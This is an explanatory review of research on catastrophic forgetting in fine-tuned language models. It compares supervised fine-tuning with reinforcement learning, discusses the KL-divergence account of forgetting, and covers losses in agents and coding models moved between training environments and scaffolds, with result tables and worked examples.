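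Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the losses in 19 fine-tuned models by comparing each with its base model. Sixteen were popular downloadable models, eight specialised for mathematics and eight for programming. Their base models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained the other three, from two Qwen3 models and a Gemma 4 model, to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

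SFT greatly improved the skills it targeted. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, and the programming models' success rate on LiveCodeBench rose from 20.1% to 55.5%. The average error of the nutrition estimates fell by more than half. General abilities fell on all 11 measures:

| Models | Ability tested | Before SFT (%) | After SFT (%) | Change (points) |
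|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | −18.6 |
| Mathematics | Following format rules while solving problems (MathIF) | 50.1 | 21.3 | −28.8 |
| Mathematics | Using the question's language (MGSM) | 90.6 | 50.2 | −40.4 |
| Programming | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 | −29.9 |
| Programming | Writing exactly three comment lines (LiveCodeBenchIF) | 31.5 | 19.1 | −12.4 |
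| Programming | Reading comprehension in English (SQuAD2.0) | 86.1 | 62.5 | −23.6 |
| Programming | Reading comprehension in French (FQuAD2.0) | 81.0 | 66.2 | −14.8 |
| Programming | Answering questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 | −33.7 |
| Programming | Reasoning about actions and plans (ACPBench) | 77.0 | 65.9 | −11.1 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | −75.4 |
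| Nutrition | Recognising that a request is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | −76.2 |

The average drop is 33.2 points, or about 23.7 without the two nutrition results. The nutrition models were trained for ten passes on 40,000 meal descriptions, all in English, so nothing in their training rewarded replying in another language or rejecting an irrelevant request. Their prompt included instructions to do both, but one of the models still gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!".

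Several of these tests measure answering habits more than knowledge. The MGSM test uses mathematics problems, but Tang and colleagues checked only whether the reply contained the word for "answer" in the right language. For the nutrition models, they looked for stock English phrases such as "contributes about". One MathIF problem asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, with the whole reply in lower case. The base model followed the rule but got the answer wrong, while the fine-tuned model found the correct answer, −13x + 3, but used capital letters. A low score on such problems does not show that the model could no longer write in lower case.

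Other researchers also found the largest losses in written answers. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) attributes most of the decline after SFT to tests that require the model to generate a response, including instruction following, programming and mathematics. Scores on other tests fell less. Harmon and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues that likewise traced most of the decline to a loss of instruction following. The falls in reading comprehension and planning in the table suggest that the damage can extend beyond instruction following, although a model also has to follow instructions to do well on those tests.

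Tang and colleagues propose leaving the fine-tuned model unchanged and having the base model revise its answers. The base model receives the question and the fine-tuned model's answer, with instructions to correct any clear mistakes. In the polynomial problem, this produced the correct remainder in lower-case letters. On average, the combination kept 92.0% of the gains from SFT and recovered 94.2% of the general ability that the fine-tuned models had lost. However, it requires running two models for every question, and it works less well when the fine-tuned model's answer is harmful. The base model mostly accepted harmful replies from models whose safety training had been removed.

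### How far the losses depend on training choices

*Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic article from Transformer, describes catastrophic forgetting as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the small networks of more than 35 years ago. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, and the article suggests that frequent updates from users would probably make the model forget its original training.

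The experiments in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* suggest that large losses are not inevitable. Forgetting became catastrophic above a certain learning rate, but suitable settings produced similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Below that threshold, smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally produced equal or larger gains without more forgetting. The main findings also held for a model with 14 billion parameters.

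The two-weight model cannot explain this result, because it ends at (3, 1) when trained to completion, whether the steps are small or moderately large. But a large network usually has many sets of weights that perform well on the new task, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. A lower learning rate may therefore keep the weights closer to their starting point, where the curvature formula predicts less damage.

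The 33.2-point average therefore applies to the particular models tested, not to SFT in general. Tang and colleagues tested finished models, most of which other developers had trained to excel at mathematics or programming. Their results do not show how much general ability those developers could have preserved with different training settings.

### Do larger models forget more?

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger models forgot more than smaller ones, in a range from 1.1 billion to 7.1 billion parameters. One might expect them to forget less, since they have more weights in which to accommodate a new task. The researchers trained BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual language models, on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining statements and writing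 headlines. After each task, they measured the percentage drop in the model's general scores from their starting values, and then averaged the five results.

The average loss in knowledge of academic subjects rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models lose more because they start with higher scores, and their figures support this. The smallest model's score fell from 27.2 to 23.8, and the largest model's fell from 33.1 to 25.6. The test, MMLU, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25. Both models finished near that level, and the smallest had started only slightly above it. In reasoning and reading comprehension, the largest model also lost more than the smallest but still finished with the higher score.

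Luo and colleagues also conclude that earlier training on a broad range of instructions reduces later forgetting. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained this way, lost 18.1% of its subject knowledge, while LLaMA lost 34.6%. But BLOOMZ, an instruction-trained version of BLOOM, lost 18.4%, while BLOOM lost 13.5%. BLOOMZ had started with a higher score and still finished slightly ahead.

Later studies disagree about whether larger models forget less. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more during fine-tuning, contrary to earlier work by Ramasesh and colleagues. It adds that larger models generally seem to forget less when the new training uses very large data sets. In *RL's Razor*, Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were trained with supervised fine-tuning to answer science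 questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three faced the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot substantially less than a 0.5-billion-parameter one when researchers fine-tuned them to translate some language pairs and tested them on others. The researchers also compared training on 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair. Forgetting began to appear at 120,000 sentences and was worse at 1.2 million.

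*CapTrack* (2026), which covers many abilities and several model families, found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. Smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations, but size did not reliably affect how well models kept most other abilities. It attributes forgetting mainly to the combination of training method, data and the ability being tested.

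## Why does reinforcement learning usually forget less than imitation?

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than imitation because the model learns from its own answers, which keeps its behaviour close to where it started. Imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given. Researchers still disagree about how much of the difference remains when the SFT settings are well chosen.

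### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model may forget little simply because it has learned little, so a fair comparison needs RL and SFT models that do equally well on the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with RL on the same prompts. Larger models wrote the mathematics and chemistry answers for SFT, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right result.

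The RL models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The researchers left out the usual KL penalty, so any tendency to stay near the base model had to come from the rest of the training.

They measured old skills on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (academic subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (programming). Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models per method. They drew each method's Pareto frontier, which shows its best score on old skills at each level of new-task accuracy.

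The RL models learned the new task with little loss of old skills, while the SFT models lost more of those skills as their accuracy on the new task rose. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old ability at moderate new-task accuracy but lost it quickly as accuracy rose further.

The pattern also appeared in OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained it to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The RL run used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, again without a KL penalty.

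### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and outputs a digit label, which is correct if both are even or both are odd. A picture of a 6 has five correct labels, just as a question to a language model can have many good answers.

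The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, from 500 pictures of each. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy the network lost on the clothes. In one SFT version, the examples labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label of the right parity.

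Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the base and trained models' outputs on the new task. A quadratic curve fitted to this relationship explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two SFT versions forgot different amounts at a given accuracy, but both lay on the same curve of forgetting against KL as RL did. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71% of the variation.

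Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Their total size gave an R² of 0.34, and scaling each change by its estimated importance to the old task raised this only to 0.58. The scaled measure resembles the curvature formula for damage, but that formula is reliable only for small changes.

If forgetting depends on KL, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples stay close to the base model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers calculated which fully correct set of labels was closest to the base model's outputs. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. So in this small task, RL's advantage came from the answers it trained the network to give, and SFT could teach those answers equally well.

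### Why a model's own answers keep it close to the base

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The base model gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. If training keeps only the model's correct answers and refits the model to them, A rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and B to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base is

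$$0.83\ln\frac{0.83}{0.5}+0.17\ln\frac{0.17}{0.1}=\ln\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 0.51.$$

Now suppose the SFT examples always give answer B. A model that imitates them perfectly has a KL of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both new models are always right, but the second has moved more than four times as far by this measure.

No policy that is always right can be closer to the base than the first one. For any such policy q,

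$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\text{base})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\text{reweighted})+\ln\frac{1}{0.6},$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when q is the reweighted policy. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this into a theorem. When rewards are 0 or 1, repeatedly reweighting the model's answers and refitting the model leads to the fully correct policy closest to the base, among those the model can represent.

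The theorem needs conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, as the researchers acknowledge. It also assumes that each update refits the policy almost completely. Smaller steps favour whichever correct answer the model already gives more often. In the example, this happens if the policy has one adjustable score per answer and is trained by very small exact gradient steps. When it reaches 99% accuracy, it gives A about 96% of the time and B only 3%. Its KL from the base is then about 0.55, still far below 2.30, but it has almost stopped giving B, which is also correct.

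These figures are for KL(new‖base), the quantity minimised in the theorem. The forgetting law uses the opposite direction, KL(base‖new), which weights each change by how often the base model gave the answer. In the example, KL(base‖new) is infinite for every policy that is always right, because the base model gives wrong answers 40% of the time and the new policy never does. Trained networks seldom reach a probability of exactly zero, so the last column below assigns a probability of 0.01 to wrong answers and 0.01 to any correct answer that the policy has dropped.

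| New policy | KL(new‖base) | KL(base‖new), with 0.01 left |
|---|---:|---:|
| A 0.83, B 0.17 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| A 0.55, B 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| Always A | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Always B | 2.30 | 3.20 |

Both measures rank the reweighted policy closest and "always B" farthest, but they rank the two in between differently. Proving that RL keeps one measure small therefore doesn't prove that it keeps the other small. In ParityMNIST, however, the two measures predicted forgetting almost equally well, with an R² of 0.93 for KL(new‖base) and 0.96 for KL(base‖new).

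### A second set of experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL forgets less, in Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average loss on the other tasks, plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

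| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

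GRPO learned less than SFT on IFEval and slightly less on MMLU with Qwen, so weaker learning might explain part of the difference in forgetting there. It cannot explain the Countdown results, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT with no average loss elsewhere.

Some of these losses may come from new habits rather than erased skills. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational replies, fell from 41.6% to zero, possibly because the model had started to treat every request as a number puzzle. After RL, the win rate was 42.0%.

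Chen and colleagues also tried "Self-SFT", in which the base model answers each question five times and then trains on its correct answers. In the example with A and B, this would give the ideal training data, with the two answers in a ratio of five to one. Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting, possibly because repeated training on a small, fixed sample pushes the model to reproduce those answers rather than the distribution they came from.

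The model forgot little or nothing when the researchers had it write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Limiting forgetting may therefore not require fully on-policy data, with new answers at every step.

### How well does the KL law hold up?

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(base‖new) and forgetting in their two smallest models. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.27, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. The 71% figure has some advantage because it comes from fitting a curve rather than a straight line.

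The correlation of 0.52 also combines three tasks with very different KL values. With Qwen, GRPO had a KL of 34.9 on Countdown and lost 0.9 points elsewhere, while Self-SFT had a KL of only 3.0 on MMLU and lost 14.0 points. Calculated separately for each task from the published values, the correlation is about 0.75 for IFEval (R² of 0.56) and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown (R² of 0.81), though each is based on only six results.

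Most of the agreement between KL and forgetting comes from the contrast between GRPO, which had low KL and little forgetting, and the two kinds of SFT. KL was a poor predictor of which kind of SFT would forget more. When the two were compared on the same model and task, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of six cases.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation in attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. They studied versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on science questions with SFT or RL. In the base model, they identified 297 heads that contributed to answering chemistry questions. The SFT model still used about 52% of them, and the RL model about 68%. The RL model also retained more of its old skills, although its KL divergence from the base model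 was larger.

This result challenges the KL law less than it seems to, because the researchers measured KL on the old tasks, while the law concerns KL on the new one. They also started RL from the SFT model rather than the base model, so the two methods had different starting points. They identified the heads using chemistry questions, so the overlap does not directly show whether the parts of the network behind other skills survived.

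Shenfeld and colleagues offer broader evidence that SFT changes the network's internal workings more than RL does. They compared how the trained models and the base model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means the relationships between the paragraphs match those in the base model. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task.

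### The dispute over negative examples

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering data sets in turn. By the end, its accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points below its best level on each data set with SFT, and 2.3 points with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty hardly changed GRPO's final average accuracy, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

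They attribute RL's advantage to the way GRPO selects what to learn from. It gives answer i the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where r_i is its reward and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the question causes no update. SFT updates the weights for every example, including questions that the model already answers well and questions far beyond its ability.

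Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as a claim about negative examples, the wrong answers that GRPO makes less likely. To test it, they trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. "1–0 REINFORCE" trains only on the model's own correct answers, while SimPO compares correct answers with wrong ones from another model.

| Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers too | Learns from correct answers only |
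|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | GRPO: less forgetting | 1–0 REINFORCE: less forgetting |
| Elsewhere | SimPO: more forgetting | SFT: more forgetting |

Forgetting depended on the source of the answers rather than the use of negative examples. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing REINFORCE without an advantage estimate. It generally learned less than GRPO, but its largest drop on other tasks was 7.7 points, compared with 38.5 for SFT.

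These experiments are weaker evidence against the selectivity that Lai and colleagues actually propose. Suppose every answer that a model could give earns a reward of 1. A REINFORCE update then averages to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Even without GRPO's advantage formula, the updates towards different answers cancel out, so the model does not change on average. They cancel only because the model samples each answer with the probability its own policy assigns to it. The selectivity may therefore be an effect of on-policy data rather than a competing explanation.

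### Does the learning rate explain the difference?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach found that suitable settings can prevent most forgetting in SFT, which also bears on the comparison with RL. They repeated the worst case that Chen and colleagues reported, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use task, gentler settings reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's older skills. Choosing settings by the new-task score alone would therefore have led to more forgetting.

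Two of the earlier studies had varied the learning rate. Chen and colleagues ran Self-SFT at two rates, a factor of ten apart. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same new-task score, even after ten passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues tried five rates for SFT in their language models, but the lowest was 0.00001, so their frontier does not cover rates below that. Lai and colleagues used 0.00001 for SFT and one-tenth of it for RL, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

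Joshi and colleagues found that careful tuning of SFT was not enough on one task, answering questions from the American bar exam. SFT could gain only 7.3 points there if the loss elsewhere had to stay within 3 points. Self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts, gained 18.5. On the other two tasks, well-tuned SFT was about as good as self-distillation. Self-distillation had a wider range of safe learning rates, but it also caused catastrophic forgetting when the rate was high. On-policy data therefore makes forgetting easier to avoid but does not always prevent it.

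This does not necessarily contradict the KL law. A lower learning rate may keep the model's outputs closer to the base model's, which the law predicts would reduce forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss predicted forgetting, but they did not test KL.

The choice of teacher also affects how far SFT has to move a model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models learned from answers written by Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own answers were more like the teacher's. The Qwen model trained with SFT outperformed the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions not used in training. In the example with A and B, a teacher whose answers resemble the model's own is like one who always gives answer A, which moves the policy by 0.69 instead of 2.30.

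### When RL also forgets

RL can cause large losses too. Lai and colleagues also tested ReMax, another RL algorithm. The model trained with it lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when prompted to reason before answering. The model trained with GRPO gained 0.8 points on the same test.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that RL may forget more when the new task is very different from what the model already does. They represented the policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for behaviour that could become the new skill. RL's objective moved the second curve to its target and left the first mostly in place, while SFT's also took probability from the first. But when the target was farther away, RL began to disturb the first curve too. With only one curve to cover both skills, RL forgot slightly more than SFT.

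### What holds in larger models

RL's advantage over ordinary SFT persists in a model somewhat larger than the 3-billion-parameter ones in *RL's Razor*. Lai and colleagues trained two other Qwen models that accept images on a shorter sequence of three tasks. The average drop from the best score was 4.4 points with SFT and 0.4 with GRPO in the 3-billion-parameter model, and 7.1 and 0.2 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model also belonged to a newer generation, so size may not be the reason for the wider gap.

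Joshi and colleagues' test of a 14-billion-parameter model supports the view that SFT settings matter in larger models, but it compared SFT with self-distillation, not with RL.

The KL law has less support at these sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted it to 3-billion-parameter language models, and the weaker correlation from Chen and colleagues comes from models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. *RL's Razor* also tested language models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, but only with SFT, so those tests do not show whether RL would keep its advantage in them. The paper describes the link between KL and forgetting as unknown in frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

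## What do language-model agents lose when trained in one environment?

A language-model agent trained by RL in one environment usually improves a great deal there and changes little elsewhere. But in a few cases, hidden by the averages, an agent lost much of its ability in another environment. Coding agents also tend to do worse in a scaffold they did not train with, although most still outperform their base models there.

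### Training in one of five environments

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time. They used the WebShop store, the BabyAI grid world and three other text-based environments. In SearchQA, an agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from the game Minecraft, and in ALFWorld, it does household tasks. The table shows the change from the base model's score in points, with the smaller model first.

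| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
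| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

Held-in scores rose by an average of 50.7 points for the smaller model and 41.5 for the larger one, while held-out scores rose by only about 3.3 and 3.4 points. Twelve of the 40 held-out scores were below the base model's, seven for the smaller model and five for the larger. Nine of these fell by less than 2.5 points, so chance may explain some of them. The other three fell by 8.7, 9.8 and 18.3 points.

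The agents learned skills that applied to new tasks, rather than simply memorising the ones they trained on. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Some skills also carried over to a different environment. The base model tended to paste a whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar, while an agent trained in SearchQA had learned to search for the key details. This raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07.

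The losses depended heavily on the test environment. Five of the twelve losses were in SearchQA, five in ALFWorld and two in WebShop. No agent got worse at TextCraft or BabyAI. Xi and colleagues suggest that SearchQA and ALFWorld are difficult because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens.", which doesn't tell the agent how to correct the action. But TextCraft matches ALFWorld on all five characteristics that the paper lists, including strict checking and sparse rewards, and every agent improved there, so something else must account for the difference between the two.

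### Did a list of actions cause the largest loss?

The largest loss came after training in BabyAI, when the larger model fell 18.3 points in WebShop. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. The other four environments provide no such list. They conclude that the agent came to depend on the list, became worse at reasoning over many steps, and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. In WebShop, an agent must write its own search terms and decide what to click. Relying on the list would be a shortcut like the one in Pong.

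This explanation does not fit all the results. The smaller model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The larger model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also lack a list. A direct test would be to train a second agent in BabyAI without the list and compare the two in WebShop. Instead, Xi and colleagues support their explanation with an example of the agent's behaviour. Dependence on the list may have contributed to the loss, but their results do not show how much.

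They also used GPT-5-mini to sort the agents' failures by cause. In WebShop, inconsistencies such as forgetting earlier results or repeating completed steps made up 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere. This suggests that some agents lost track of long tasks, which is a broader problem than choosing invalid actions.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that help an agent keep its abilities in other environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The base model scored close to zero in WebShop and SciWorld, so it had almost no ability there to lose, and the researchers gave it some preliminary training before the main experiments. In early tests,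 scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose.

Agents trained in Sokoban or SciWorld kept more of their ability in other environments than agents trained in ALFWorld did. Liu and colleagues link this to how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the tasks require. Realism mattered less. Agents trained on Sokoban's grid puzzles did better in SciWorld than agents trained in ALFWorld did, even though SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's.

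Four environments are too few to rule out other explanations for this ranking, and the ranking may not hold for other models. Xi and colleagues' ALFWorld agents improved slightly, on average, in other environments. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the first property. When they added small amounts of irrelevant information to the agent's observations without changing the task, performance in other environments consistently improved. An agent trained this way has to learn which details matter. BabyAI's list may have the opposite effect, because it spares the agent work that it would otherwise practise.

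After RL in one environment, the agents' performance stayed stable in other environments that the preliminary training examples had covered, but fell significantly in environments those examples had left out. Letting the model reason step by step during RL helped preserve performance in other environments, though it did not always raise the score in the training environment.

### Training in several environments

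Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Agents mostly kept the first skill while learning the second. One agent scored 86.50 in WebShop after training there, and 86.32 after further training in TextCraft, where it reached 82.50. Across the 20 pairs, the score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points after training in the second. The largest fall was in TextCraft, from 80.88 to 71.63 after training in SearchQA. The losses may have been small partly because RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

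In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent trained in sequence scored lower in the second environment than an agent trained only there. The average difference across all pairs was 2.3 points. An agent trained first in ALFWorld scored 75.59 in BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for an agent trained in BabyAI alone. These figures are less favourable than the paper's conclusion that agents trained in sequence did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there.

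Training in a second environment did not reliably prevent losses in the other three. After training in two environments, 20 of the agents' 60 scores in untrained environments were below the base model's, compared with five of 20 after training in one. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop produced one of the worst results, a BabyAI score of 49.65 against the base model's 67.00, although training in either environment alone had raised the BabyAI score above the base model's. The effect of training in two environments in sequence is therefore hard to predict from the effect of training in each one alone.

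The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in SearchQA and then BabyAI scored 25.00 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 40.63. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better starting point. Training in SearchQA after BabyAI raised the WebShop score from 10.25 to 33.71, above the base model's 28.59. This does not prove that the agent had kept its WebShop skill through BabyAI training, because SearchQA teaches search skills useful in WebShop.

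In longer experiments, a model trained in all five environments in turn ended up performing about as well as one trained on a random mixture of tasks from all five, and the order made little difference. The model trained in sequence forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere had helped least. The comparison does not show whether training on a mixture preserves skills in other environments, because both models trained in all five, leaving none for a held-out test.

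### Moving coding agents between scaffolds

For a coding agent, the scaffold is part of the environment. The scaffold determines which tools the model can use, how it must request them and what it sees in return. A model can therefore face a familiar programming problem in an unfamiliar scaffold.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared four fine-tuned coding models and their base models in four scaffolds. OpenHands is the scaffold developers most often use to collect training examples for open models. Claude Code and OpenCode are terminal coding programs that include a planning phase. mini-swe-agent, at about 100 lines, does little more than let the model run terminal commands. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, with the change from the base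 model in brackets.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
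| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius learned from examples collected with OpenHands, while SERA's developers used a different process. Nex-N1 did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands but much worse in the other two scaffolds, even though it learned from examples in several formats.

Thangarajah and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models' scores vary more between scaffolds than the base models' scores do. The gap between the scores on the best and worst scaffolds is 21.0 points for the base model Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but 27.8 to 44.2 for the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning made the models dependent on particular scaffolds.

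The comparison changes when each drop is measured as a percentage of the model's original score. If a new scaffold halved every model's score, Qwen3-32B would lose 14.5 points and SWE-Lego 26.3, even if both depended equally on the original scaffold. Between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score. The three models fine-tuned from it lost smaller shares: 29% for SWE-Lego, 51% for SERA and 69% for Nex-N1. Nebius does fit the researchers' account, since it lost 59% of its score while its base model lost 44%.

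Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models outperformed their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons that used the same scaffold for both. SWE-Lego's advantage over its base model was larger in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Nebius kept only about a quarter of its 24.5-point OpenHands advantage in mini-swe-agent, but it still solved more problems than its base model. These models mostly failed to transfer all of their new skill to another scaffold, rather than losing skill they had before fine-tuning.

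The OpenHands scores of all four fine-tuned models are previously reported results, but Thangarajah and colleagues ran the tests in the other scaffolds themselves. Differences in test settings may therefore account for part of the drops.

One small model scored far below its base model when tested outside the scaffold it was trained with. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares models trained for the SWE-agent scaffold with the Qwen2.5-Coder models they came from. After training, the seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.0 to 24.51 within the scaffold, with a limit of ten steps, but fell from 52.92 to 5.85 without it. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.57 without the scaffold, slightly above its base model's 64.07. It is unclear from these scores whether the smaller model lost the ability to write the code or only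 the habit of answering directly.

### Format, context length and planning

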